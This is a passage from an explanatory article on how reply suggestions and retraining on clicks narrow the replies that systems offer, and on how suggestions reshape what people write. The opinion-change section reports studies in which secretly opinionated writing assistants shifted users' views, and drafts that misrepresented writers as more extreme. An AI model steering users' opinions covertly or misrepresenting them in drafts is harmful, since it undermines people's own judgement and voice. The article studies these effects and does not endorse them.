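so the company retires one of them about 81% of the time, for no reason but luck. More data makes this worse, because exact ties become rarer. With 100 displays each, the company would retire one of them about 94% of the time.

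Smart Reply suggested about 12,900 distinct replies a day that fell into 376 intents, or roughly 34 per intent. If a company compared 34 equally good replies in pairs, broke ties at random and kept the winners, only one reply would remain after six rounds.

Retiring one of two equally good replies does not reduce acceptances, but the same rule sometimes retires a reply that is better than the one it keeps. If operators accept one reply 40% of the time and the other 30%, the better one will have fewer acceptances after ten displays of each in about 24% of cases. Once the company has retired it, later records cannot show the mistake.

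If the company keeps showing the trailing reply in a random 10% of messages, and that reply is the better one, it would have the higher overall acceptance rate after another thousand messages about 96% of the time. If the trailing reply is worse, showing it results in one fewer acceptance per hundred messages. If the two are equally good, the trailing reply would be ahead after those thousand messages about 40% of the time. Continued random display therefore keeps a reply from falling behind permanently, although nine in ten messages still get the same reply at any given time.

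### Small preferences that compound

Chance matters less when a company has plenty of data, but slight preferences can then add up. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a model that generates several candidates, lets a user pick one, and learns to imitate the picks. If $p_t(x)$ is the share of the model's output that is reply $x$ in round $t$, then

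$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x),$$

where $H_t(x)$ is how often users pick $x$ relative to how often the model produces it.

Suppose a model writes only tracking links and apologies, in equal numbers, and each operator sees two drafts drawn independently. Operators who see one of each pick the link 55% of the time. Each time the model is retrained on the selected drafts, the link's share grows from $p$ to $p + 0.1\,p(1-p)$. It reaches 52.5% after one round, 73% after ten and 99.5% after 52, which is a year of weekly retraining. By then hardly any operators would see both kinds of draft, though those who did would still pick the apology 45% of the time.

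Wei and colleagues prove that a model trained only on users' picks can settle only when users like all the replies it still produces equally. Showing more candidates at once speeds up the narrowing because it makes selection stricter. They also model users' tastes as drifting towards what they see. A reply with a large enough initial lead in both the model's output and users' tastes then takes over completely.

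They also study what happens when training mixes users' picks with a fixed set of reference data:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,g(x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of the training data that comes from picks, and $g(x)$ is the reply's share of the reference data. In a support log, replies that operators wrote without seeing suggestions could serve as the reference. If these replies made up 10% of the data, and links and apologies were equally common among them, the link's share in the example would settle at 69% instead of approaching 100%. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always leads to a single stable mixture. Their proof seems to need far more than the 10% used here, since its bound would require picks to be less than a sixth of the data.

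#### When people want different things

Operators don't all share one preference, and disagreement among them can preserve variety. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop in which one kind of user makes a share $q$ of the picks and another kind makes the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model keeps producing what each group likes. If the first group's favourites settle at a share $a$ of the output, then

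$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \le a \le \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}.$$

The term $\kappa_1$ limits how readily the first group picks the other group's favourite, relative to its own, and $\kappa_2$ does the same for the second group. Suppose 20% of operators prefer the apology and the rest prefer the link. If both terms are 0.1, the apology keeps between 11% and 22% of the output. If $\kappa_1$ is 0.2 or more, the formula no longer guarantees the apology any share. This is a concern for reply suggestions because an operator who would rather apologise may still send the link to save typing, and her acceptance then counts towards the majority's reply.

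The guarantee also assumes that people choose from a very large number of candidates. With only three candidates, a minority's preferred reply can disappear from the suggestions even if that minority would always choose it. Suppose the software draws three drafts independently from the model, and operators always take their favourite if it is there. How often the model goes on to suggest the apology depends on what operators do when their favourite is missing and on what the company uses for training.

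| How the loop works | Apology's share at the start | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators without their favourite accept the other reply | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| The same, but every set contains both replies | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Operators without their favourite type it, and training includes typed replies | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the first case, the operators who want the apology see it less often each round, so they pick it less often. Once a reply is rare, it can recover only if more than a third of operators prefer it. The other two rows show that guaranteeing the reply a place, or learning from what people write when it is missing, can prevent the loss.

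### Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news, have the same loop. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated one in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). Each of 100 users chose one item per round, and ten new items arrived every round. Users knew fairly well, but not perfectly, what they would like, and they were more likely to choose items higher on the list. The researchers paired each user with the one the system rated most similar and measured how much their choices overlapped. They compared this with the overlap under perfect recommendations, since people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices anyway.

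When the researchers trained a recommender only once, the extra overlap was small and faded. When they retrained it every round on all the data so far, the overlap kept growing beyond the ideal level without benefiting users. Users who benefited less from their recommendations generally had more of this extra overlap. Two of the recommenders made users about equally alike, but one concentrated choices on fewer items, so a company that monitors only one kind of narrowing could miss another.

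*T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for such simulations, rebuilt the experiment from its published description and found a similar pattern with 400 runs per recommender instead of ten. In a further simulation, the creators of the items adapted to what users chose. Each creator's range of items narrowed under every recommender, even one that recommended at random. Editors who write stock replies for a support team could narrow the selection in the same way, by writing more of whatever operators accept.

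The same work exposed a weakness in the measure of overlap, which stays at zero if two users always choose different items, even if those items become nearly identical. A company that counts distinct drafts from a language model could similarly overestimate their variety, since a thousand different drafts may all make the same offer in the same tone.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated how the choice of recommender affects how quickly a user's interests narrow. In their model, seeing an item changes the user's interest in it, whether or not the user clicks. A recommender that always had access to the user's current interests narrowed them faster than ones that had to learn from clicks, including Thompson sampling. Recommending at random was slowest but still narrowed them eventually. Adding random exploration usually slowed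 the process, but sometimes sped it up by finding the most self-reinforcing items.

The result follows largely from the assumption that exposure makes interests more extreme. This assumption may fit political news better than support chat, where repeatedly seeing tracking links is unlikely to make an operator like them more and more. The advice about new material is easier to apply. Jiang and colleagues show that a system can avoid the problem by limiting how often anyone sees an item, which requires a steady supply of new items.

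Real data confirm part of the loop. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) summarises a study by Jadidinejad and colleagues that used records of randomly chosen items. They found that a new model trained or tested on logged feedback tended to resemble the system that had collected it. If the old system favoured popular items, the data were skewed towards them too. Evidence on whether people's choices narrow as a result is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which the films people watched became less varied over time, a Facebook study in which people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm, and several studies of online news that found evidence against narrowing.

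### Evidence from language models

Researchers have proved more about this loop in language models than they have observed in real use. Wei and colleagues' results from image generators and GPT-2, a small language model, matched their theory, but such experiments can't show how strong the effect is in a product. The closest field evidence comes from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The range of concepts in the conversations narrowed around the release of new model versions. The paper describes this as partial support for a loop between users and models. But new versions differ from old ones in many ways, so training on users' feedback may not have caused the narrowing.

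*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) reports a comparison by Guo and colleagues in which training models to follow instructions made their vocabulary more varied but their sentence structures and meanings less varied. The comparison didn't test repeated retraining on users' clicks, but it shows that a company using generated drafts could miss a loss of variety if it only counted different words.

### What people click when suggestions vary

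In theory, a system that learns from clicks might drift towards bland replies because they suit more messages. People sometimes cite Google's replacement for the first Smart Reply model as an example. Henderson and colleagues report that after they added a bonus for common replies, which they tuned on live clicks, its suggestions became shorter and more generic, and users were more likely to find them appropriate and click them.

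One of their examples is the message "Did you manage to print the document?" Without the bonus, the system suggested "It's printed.", "I have printed it." and "Yes, all done." With it, the suggestions were "Yes, I did.", "Yes, it's done." and "No, I didn't." The second set would suit many other questions, so it makes suggestions more alike across messages, but it is also more varied than the first set because it lets the user say no.

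The bonus also corrected a fault in training. The new model learned to distinguish real replies from randomly drawn ones, and common replies appeared so often among the random ones that it learned to avoid them. The first Smart Reply model had favoured common replies too much, so Kannan and colleagues penalised replies that would fit almost any message. Clicks moved Google's suggestions towards generic replies, but those suggestions had started out too specific, so further clicks would not necessarily make them more generic. Better training data and extra information, such as the subject line, later raised the new model's click rate from 88% to 104% of the first model's.

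Two live tests suggest that people click more when the replies within a set differ. When Kannan and colleagues turned off Smart Reply's rules for variety and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms. They turned off all the rules at once, so the test doesn't show whether removing near-duplicates or guaranteeing that the set included a refusal mattered more.

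The other test was on Skype. Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi (2019), in *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, found that Skype's model often picked replies that were nearly identical. For "I'm betting on snow tomorrow", its top five replies before any filtering were versions of "I hope so" or "I hope so too". Their new model added a random element to represent the user's unknown intention. For each message, it drew 300 possible intentions, found the best-matching reply for each, and suggested the three replies that were the best match most often.

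People judged the suggestions for 2,000 test messages. The table compares the new model with the old one, and with a simpler method that penalised replies for resembling each other. All three filtered out obvious duplicates.

| Method | Sets with near-duplicates | Judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 31.7% | 7.8% |
| Old model with a penalty for similarity | 19.4% | 12.0% |
| New model | 19.9% | 8.0% |

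Suggesting worse replies is an easy way to increase variety, and the penalty had this effect. The new model removed about as many near-duplicates with hardly any loss of accuracy. In a two-week live test on 10% of users, it raised the click rate by 4.7%. Clicks rose by 10.3% in second position and 6.7% in third, with no significant change in first. The two models usually agreed on the first reply and differed on the others, so this pattern fits the explanation that variety caused the gain.

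### Scoring sets instead of single replies

Even if people click more on varied sets of replies, whether a system learns variety from those clicks depends on what it scores. Suppose 60% of people who get an invitation want to accept, 25% want to decline and 15% want to ask what time it starts. A ranker that scores each reply on its own gives about 0.6 each to "Yes, I can.", "Sure, I'll be there." and "I'll be there!", and 0.25 to "Sorry, I can't." It therefore shows the three acceptances, which together suit only 60% of people.

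The value of a whole set $S$ is the chance that it contains something the person wants:

$$V(S) = \sum_i P(i)\,\mathbf{1}[S \text{ contains a reply with intent } i].$$

By this measure, a second acceptance adds nothing, while a refusal adds 25 percentage points and the question about the time adds 15. A program rewarded for any click on the set would therefore learn to include all three intents, without a separate rule for variety.

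Towle and Zhou (2023), in *Model-Based Simulation for Optimising Smart Reply*, use a more flexible version of this measure. It replaces the yes-or-no test with the similarity between the reply $y$ that the person wants and the closest suggestion:

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\max_{s \in S}\, \text{similarity}(s,y)\right].$$

Their system estimates it by using the model that ranks the replies to simulate what the person might want to send. It can then compare all 455 sets of three from a shortlist of 15. On two public collections of dialogue, the system improved on the best existing methods by up to 21% on a measure of relevance and up to 18% on a measure of variety.

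The shortlist can limit the final suggestions, because a ranker that scores each reply separately may fill all 15 places with near-copies. *End-to-End Autoregressive Retrieval via Bootstrapping for Smart Reply Systems* (Towle and Zhou, 2023) addresses this with a model that chooses each reply based on the message and the replies it has already chosen. The model learned from sets of replies that a slower program had assembled from shortlists of 100. Relevance rose by 5% to 18% and variety by 0.5% to 63%, depending on the dataset. No live test of either method has been published.

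Scoring suggestions as a set has limits in a feedback loop. Three suggestions can cover only the three most common intents, so a reply that 5% of people want may never appear. The best set may also be the same for every invitation, which keeps the total number of distinct replies small. And if the ranker already predicts that almost no one will ask about the time, simulations based on it will include few people who want to ask.

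### Remedies

#### Rules about each set

Smart Reply kept its suggestions varied mainly by showing at most one reply per intent. If the system were retrained on users' selections, this rule would stop one common intent from filling every place. It would do less to preserve different wordings of the same intent, because the highest-scoring wording would collect all the clicks for that message. The rule also depends on the list of intents. Google began with about 100 and expanded the list by computer. On a typical day, users saw 97% of the intents in use and chose 83% of them, so few had gone out of use. But that system didn't learn its ranking from clicks, so the figures don't show how well the rule would preserve variety under repeated retraining.

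A second rule guaranteed a refusal. If the top two replies included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, the software searched again among refusals only and put the best one third. When every reply was a no, it added a yes in the same way. Kannan and colleagues introduced the rule because their model gave refusals low scores, perhaps since people agree more often or prefer to decline less directly. A ranker trained on clicks could otherwise exclude refusals permanently, which the reserved place prevents. However, this protects only the kinds of reply that the designers thought of, so a support company might reserve a place for refunds and still lose replies that offer a phone call.

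#### Exploration and recent data

Planned exploration can protect replies that nobody reserved a place for. The system that chose Microsoft's help topics, described in the last section, used Thompson sampling for this. Sajeev and colleagues used one round of random draws to cut more than 1,000 candidate topics to about 25, and a second to choose up to six for display. As a safeguard, the software compared the total score of the chosen topics with that of the editors' list and showed whichever list scored higher. This spares customers some of the worst experiments, but it also leaves fewer chances to find out whether topics that look poor are actually useful.

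Records from exploration are also more useful for training. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting the data to correct for what the recommender had shown reduced homogenisation and left users better off. But weighting can't replace exploration, because a reply that the system has stopped showing produces no new data to weight.

Training only on recent data discards old clicks, and Chaney and colleagues mention it as a way to stop popular items from dominating indefinitely. But it can also work like the retirement rule. Microsoft counted clicks and survey answers over a moving window so that topics which did badly would eventually disappear. The software considered only topics with counts, so a topic that did badly by chance and then went unshown for long enough would lose its records and drop out. A company could avoid this by giving expired replies a fresh start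 instead of removing them.

#### Learning from what people type

All of these remedies are limited to replies already on the list. Microsoft found new candidates by looking at cases where customers ignored the suggested topics and typed a question. Another part of the bot answered the question, and customers were then given the same survey. Once a day, a program checked whether any of these answers should be added to the candidates for the settings page the customer had come from.

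An answer first needed a minimum number of trials, such as ten. The program then estimated the probability that the answer solved fewer problems than the null option, which here meant leaving customers to type. If that probability was low enough, the program added it to the list. The answer kept its survey record but started with no clicks, because clicks on the two kinds of suggestion weren't comparable. Customers saw only topics that scored above the null option.

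This threshold works better for customers with uncommon needs than one based on popularity. A topic that only a few customers need can qualify if it solves the problem for most of those who find it. However, it may still rank low afterwards, because the ranking also depends on clicks and most people who visit the page will have no reason to click it.

A support company could use the same approach with operators' overrides. If several operators ignore the suggestions for missing parcels and offer to phone, software could group those messages, and an editor could turn them into a stock reply. The editor would need to remove anything that only those operators knew, such as what a courier had told them. The company could then show the new reply at random to a small share of operators, including some who hadn't written anything like it, and compare their customers' outcomes with those of customers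 whose operators got the usual set.

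## How suggestions change what people write

Suggestions may influence even the replies that operators type themselves, because an operator has often just looked at three suggestions before typing her own reply. Some of the remedies for narrowing rely on these typed replies and assume that they show what operators want to say.

Suggestions can change people's words, and perhaps their opinions, before the log records anything, so a better ranker or weighting formula wouldn't undo the effect. This can happen even if the company never retrains its software on clicks, which would separately change which suggestions people see.

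### Effort, anchoring and changed minds

Suppose an operator normally apologises for a late parcel before explaining the delay. The software suggests a blunt explanation with no apology, and she sends a similar reply. She may still prefer to apologise but have wanted to save typing. She may have started from the draft and stayed close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Or she may now think apologies are unnecessary, in which case she will leave them out tomorrow too, whatever the software suggests.

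The log looks the same in all three cases, but experiments could tell them apart.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Make typing easier, for example with dictation, and keep the suggestions the same | Her replies move back towards her usual style |
| Anchoring | Show a blunt draft to half of the operators and a warm one to the rest, then have everyone write in an empty box | The replies still differ, although nobody could save any typing |
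| Lasting change of view | Switch the suggestions off for some weeks and compare her with operators who never had them | Her replies are still blunter than theirs |

### Effects on wording and tone

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs on touchscreens. The keyboard always offered three likely next words for four of the photographs, offered none for another four, and offered them for the other four only when its confidence in them was high. The researchers counted the words in each finished caption that the keyboard would have offered before their first letter was typed. This count depends on the text, not on how people entered it, so the researchers could also make it for captions written without suggestions.

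Without suggestions, captions averaged 14.6 words, including 6.7 that the keyboard wouldn't have predicted. With suggestions always on, they averaged 13.9 words, including 5.6 unpredicted ones. People seemed to leave out colours in particular. The keyboard's predictions weren't based on the photograph, so someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it and leave out "green".

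People wrote their longest captions without suggestions, when they had to type every letter. Saving effort can't fully explain this, because people who only wanted to save effort should have written their shortest captions when typing took the most work. Arnold (2020) also reported, in a dissertation, that suggesting whole phrases made writing more predictable than suggesting single words did, and that positively slanted phrases led people to write more positively.

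*Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023) studied ready-made replies at work. In July 2022, 346 employees of two large German companies answered 12 emails adapted from a sales manager's inbox. One group chose among three replies written by other employees, and a second chose among three generated by an email service. A third group saw the generated replies but had only a few seconds for each email. Everyone could type their own reply instead, and the suggestions appeared in random order. A Google program scored how positive each text was, from −1 to 1.

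| Suggestions | Score of suggestions | Score of replies sent | Emails answered with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by employees | 0.36 | 0.47 | 92.1% |
| Generated | 0.55 | 0.58 | 87.4% |
| Generated, with a time limit | 0.55 | 0.64 | 83.0% |

Replies were more positive when the suggestions were more positive. But people took a suggestion about nine times in ten, so much of the difference follows from which suggestions they were shown. Wenker decided against including a group without suggestions because it would have had no suggested sentiment to measure. Without that group, we can't tell whether the generated suggestions made these employees' replies more or less positive than what they would have written on their own.

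People with a time limit accepted fewer suggestions than people without one, which is surprising if people accept suggestions to save effort. The drop was largest for emails that the suggestions answered badly. For one email that asked two questions, acceptance fell from 70% to 54%. Wenker thinks that hurried people who saw no good suggestion typed an answer instead of spending time on the list. Replies from people with a time limit were nevertheless slightly more positive.

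The third experiment did have groups without suggestions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o gave 65 of them, chosen at random, inline suggestions of up to ten words.

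Indian and American texts became more alike with suggestions, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple program guessed the writer's country correctly for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the leave emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so the program could barely tell the groups apart. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the increased similarity, since suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

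Agarwal and colleagues also found that suggestions shifted Indians' writing towards unaided American writing more than they shifted Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing. This difference is less certain than the overall convergence, because both shifts were small and the statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they came from only 118 people. Examples from the essays make the direction more believable. Indians writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

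From the log alone, the suggestions would have seemed to suit Indian participants better than Americans. Indians accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in each task, compared with 19% for Americans, even though the first food suggested was always pizza or sushi and the first festival was always Christmas.

### Effects on opinion

Experiments on whether suggestions change people's views have mostly used political and social questions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that continued their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed each participant's assistant to argue either that social media is good for society or that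 it is bad.

People who used the favourable assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

Jakesch and colleagues compared fast and slow writers to see how much of the assistants' effect on the writing came from convenience. They scored each post from −1 for critical to 1 for favourable. The assistants shifted the average score by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Convenience therefore seems to explain only part of the effect. An experiment that varied the effort required would give stronger evidence, because people in this study chose how long to spend,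 and the slower writers may have had firmer opinions.

The researchers also had no record of what participants had thought beforehand. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In one, 1,097 people gave their opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before writing. Those who then wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

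In the other experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing. Writing with the assistant shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading its arguments as a list shifted them less, so new information doesn't fully explain the effect. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They typed everything themselves, so saving effort can't explain their shift. Participants were surveyed straight after writing, so it isn't known whether the change lasted even a week.

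For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated assistant and asked what they had been thinking. Writers often saw a suggestion before they had worked out what to say, so they judged the suggested idea and built on it instead of finding their own. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

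Suggestions probably change opinions less in support work. An operator who knows the shop's rules forbid a refund won't start to believe otherwise because of a suggestion. But she may have weaker views about whether to apologize for a late parcel, or how warm an apology should be.

### What happens to the evidence

Suppose someone gets a message from a colleague inviting her to tomorrow's meeting. Without suggestions, she would have written, "I can't make it, but please send me the notes." The software offers "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I can't." The refusal looks curt, so she taps "Sure, I'll be there." and then spends an hour in a meeting she had meant to skip. The log shows that she accepted a suggestion at once and didn't edit it, which is the best result it can record.

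Suppose 1,000 people get such an invitation. Without suggestions, 600 would accept and 400 would decline, but with suggestions, 50 of those 400 accept. An analyst who reads the sent messages will conclude that 65% of people wanted to come. To discover the mistake, the company would have to withhold suggestions from a random group. It would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then it would learn only the net effect, because people who declined because of the suggestions would cancel out some of those who accepted because of them.

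#### Edit cost

Edits have a similar problem. Let $w$ be the warmth of the reply an operator would write unprompted, $d$ the warmth of the draft, and $a$ the strength of the draft's pull, from 0 to 1. Her final text then has warmth

$$f = w + a(d - w),$$

and the change she makes to the draft is

$$f - d = (1-a)(w - d).$$

Suppose she would have written a reply of warmth 8 on her own, the draft has warmth 2, and $a$ is 0.5. She then sends a reply of warmth 5. Her edit is 3 points, but the draft was 6 points from her own reply, so the log records only half of the disagreement. A model trained on the final text estimates her preferred warmth as 5.

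A company could estimate $a$ by varying the drafts at random and measuring how much the final texts change. If drafts that are 2 points warmer lead to final texts that are 1 point warmer, $a$ is 0.5. The average unprompted warmth is then $(f - ad)/(1-a)$, which is 8 in the example. This assumes that $a$ is the same for everyone and for every draft, so measuring a group that sees no suggestions would be more reliable.

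*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* provides evidence that light editing can hide a large difference between an AI draft and the writer's own text. In its main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then had the chance to edit AI-written versions. They left 77% of these untouched, so a measure based on the amount of editing would give most of the drafts a perfect score. Yet readers who didn't know which texts were AI-written rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they read the AI versions. Most of the writers said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

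#### Replies that people typed themselves

Using only typed replies doesn't fully avoid the problem, because some of Wenker's participants typed a suggestion out word for word instead of clicking it, apparently to feel more in control. A log would record these replies as overrides.

Suggestions still influence a text after the copied words are removed. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who had seen an AI suggestion wrote texts that resembled it in structure and sentiment as well as vocabulary. The resemblance was stronger when they had seen a complete answer than when they had seen an outline. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the final essays, even after accounting for text the writers had accepted directly. Some of those topics might have appeared anyway, because the assistant was continuing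 what people had already begun to write.

Replies influenced by suggestions can also bias a comparison between two systems. Suppose a company scores its old and new rankers by how closely their suggestions match what operators wrote. The operators saw the old ranker's suggestions when they wrote their replies, so the old ranker has an advantage even if operators would have preferred the new one's suggestions.

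### When people welcome the change

Suggestions can change what people write without distorting it. Operators might send better replies because a suggestion showed them a clearer way to explain a refund. In the caption experiment, 24 of the 124 captions with typing errors came from the keyboard that always offered suggestions, while 73 came from the one that never did. Participants also much preferred having suggestions. In an early test by Buschek and colleagues, 30 people typically agreed that the suggestions had led them to use words they wouldn't have used on their own, and also that they had authored their emails.

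The UK study of political opinions offers stronger support for this view. Its participants had already written their own paragraphs, so choosing the AI version saved them no work. They still preferred it 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did. People may recognise their view in a text even when they struggle to express it themselves.

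But the same people objected to some of the ways the AI versions represented them. Warning a new group of writers about these effects did not change how often they edited the AI text or how often they preferred it. The writers may have accepted a more extreme tone to get a clearer paragraph, since they could choose only between whole texts. When the researchers trained models to reduce the effects that writers disliked, people accepted the results less often. A company that chooses drafts by how often people accept them could therefore end up favouring the ones that misrepresent people more.

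If people learn better phrasing from suggestions, they should write better after the suggestions are gone. *Borrowed or kept?* compared people who wrote essays without AI, people who had to produce their own ideas while using AI, and people who mostly adopted its text. All of them then wrote an essay unaided. Those who had produced their own ideas scored 0.17 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had on an essay from before the experiment, while those who had adopted AI text scored 0.49 points lower. The scores of the group without AI hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the gap, because people who adopted the AI's text had done less writing. The unaided test also came right after the AI sessions and measured reasoning, so it is weak evidence about whether months of good suggestions would improve an operator's apologies.

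### How to collect better evidence

#### Messages and operators without suggestions

The simplest remedy is to withhold suggestions from a small random share of messages, which adds little work. LivePerson estimates that a suggestion saves 25 seconds when an operator sends it unchanged and wastes 5 seconds when the operator ignores it. If operators send 30% of suggestions unchanged and ignore the rest, withholding them from 1,000 messages would add 300 × 25 − 700 × 5 = 4,000 seconds of work, or just over an hour.

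However, an operator who sees suggestions all day may carry their phrasing into messages written without them. A company should therefore also keep some operators off suggestions for months, preferably from when they join. It could then look for lasting effects by switching suggestions off for some of the other operators and comparing the two groups. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* used a short version of this design, in which people classified 60 tissue samples with AI help and then 25 without it.

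#### Asking for a reply first

The software could also ask the operator for her own reply before showing a suggestion, which would record what she wanted to say and how much the suggestion changed her reply. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

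Once an operator has written a full reply, a suggestion can't save her much work, so a company could do this only occasionally. It could more often ask for a few words about what she wants to say. Zindulka and colleagues built an email app in which people tap a sentence in the incoming email and can type a short response or instruction before the software helps to complete the reply. In a test with 126 people, the replies varied more in content than those from a design in which AI wrote the first draft. Similarly, in the study of political opinions, the AI versions changed readers' impressions about half as much when the model worked from a writer's full paragraph as when it had only a numerical rating of the writer's opinion.

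#### Warnings and similarity meters

Telling people that suggestions may influence them is easier but less reliable. Warnings reduced the faulty AI's influence in the tissue experiments, but in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in opinion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes a meter that shows writers how similar their text is to the suggestion as they type. Writers used it to decide when to paraphrase. That may help them sound like themselves, but it could make the log harder to interpret, because a paraphrased suggestion looks more like independent evidence than a copied one.

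#### Checking later whether people stand by their replies

Having operators re-edit their replies when they aren't rushed can show whether they stand by what they sent, as well as what they were too busy to fix. The company could give an operator some of last week's replies to re-edit without saying which ones she wrote with suggestions available. If it had withheld suggestions at random, it could compare how often she changed replies written with and without them. More changes to the assisted replies would suggest that she had accepted wording she didn't really want. If she kept wording that she first saw in a suggestion, that would be better evidence that she likes it than her original click.

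For invitations, the company could check whether people later cancel the meetings they accept. If people who are shown suggestions accept more meetings but also cancel more of them, some of the extra acceptances were probably not what they wanted. Some people who meant to decline will attend anyway because they said they would, so the company would also have to ask people whether they were glad they had accepted.
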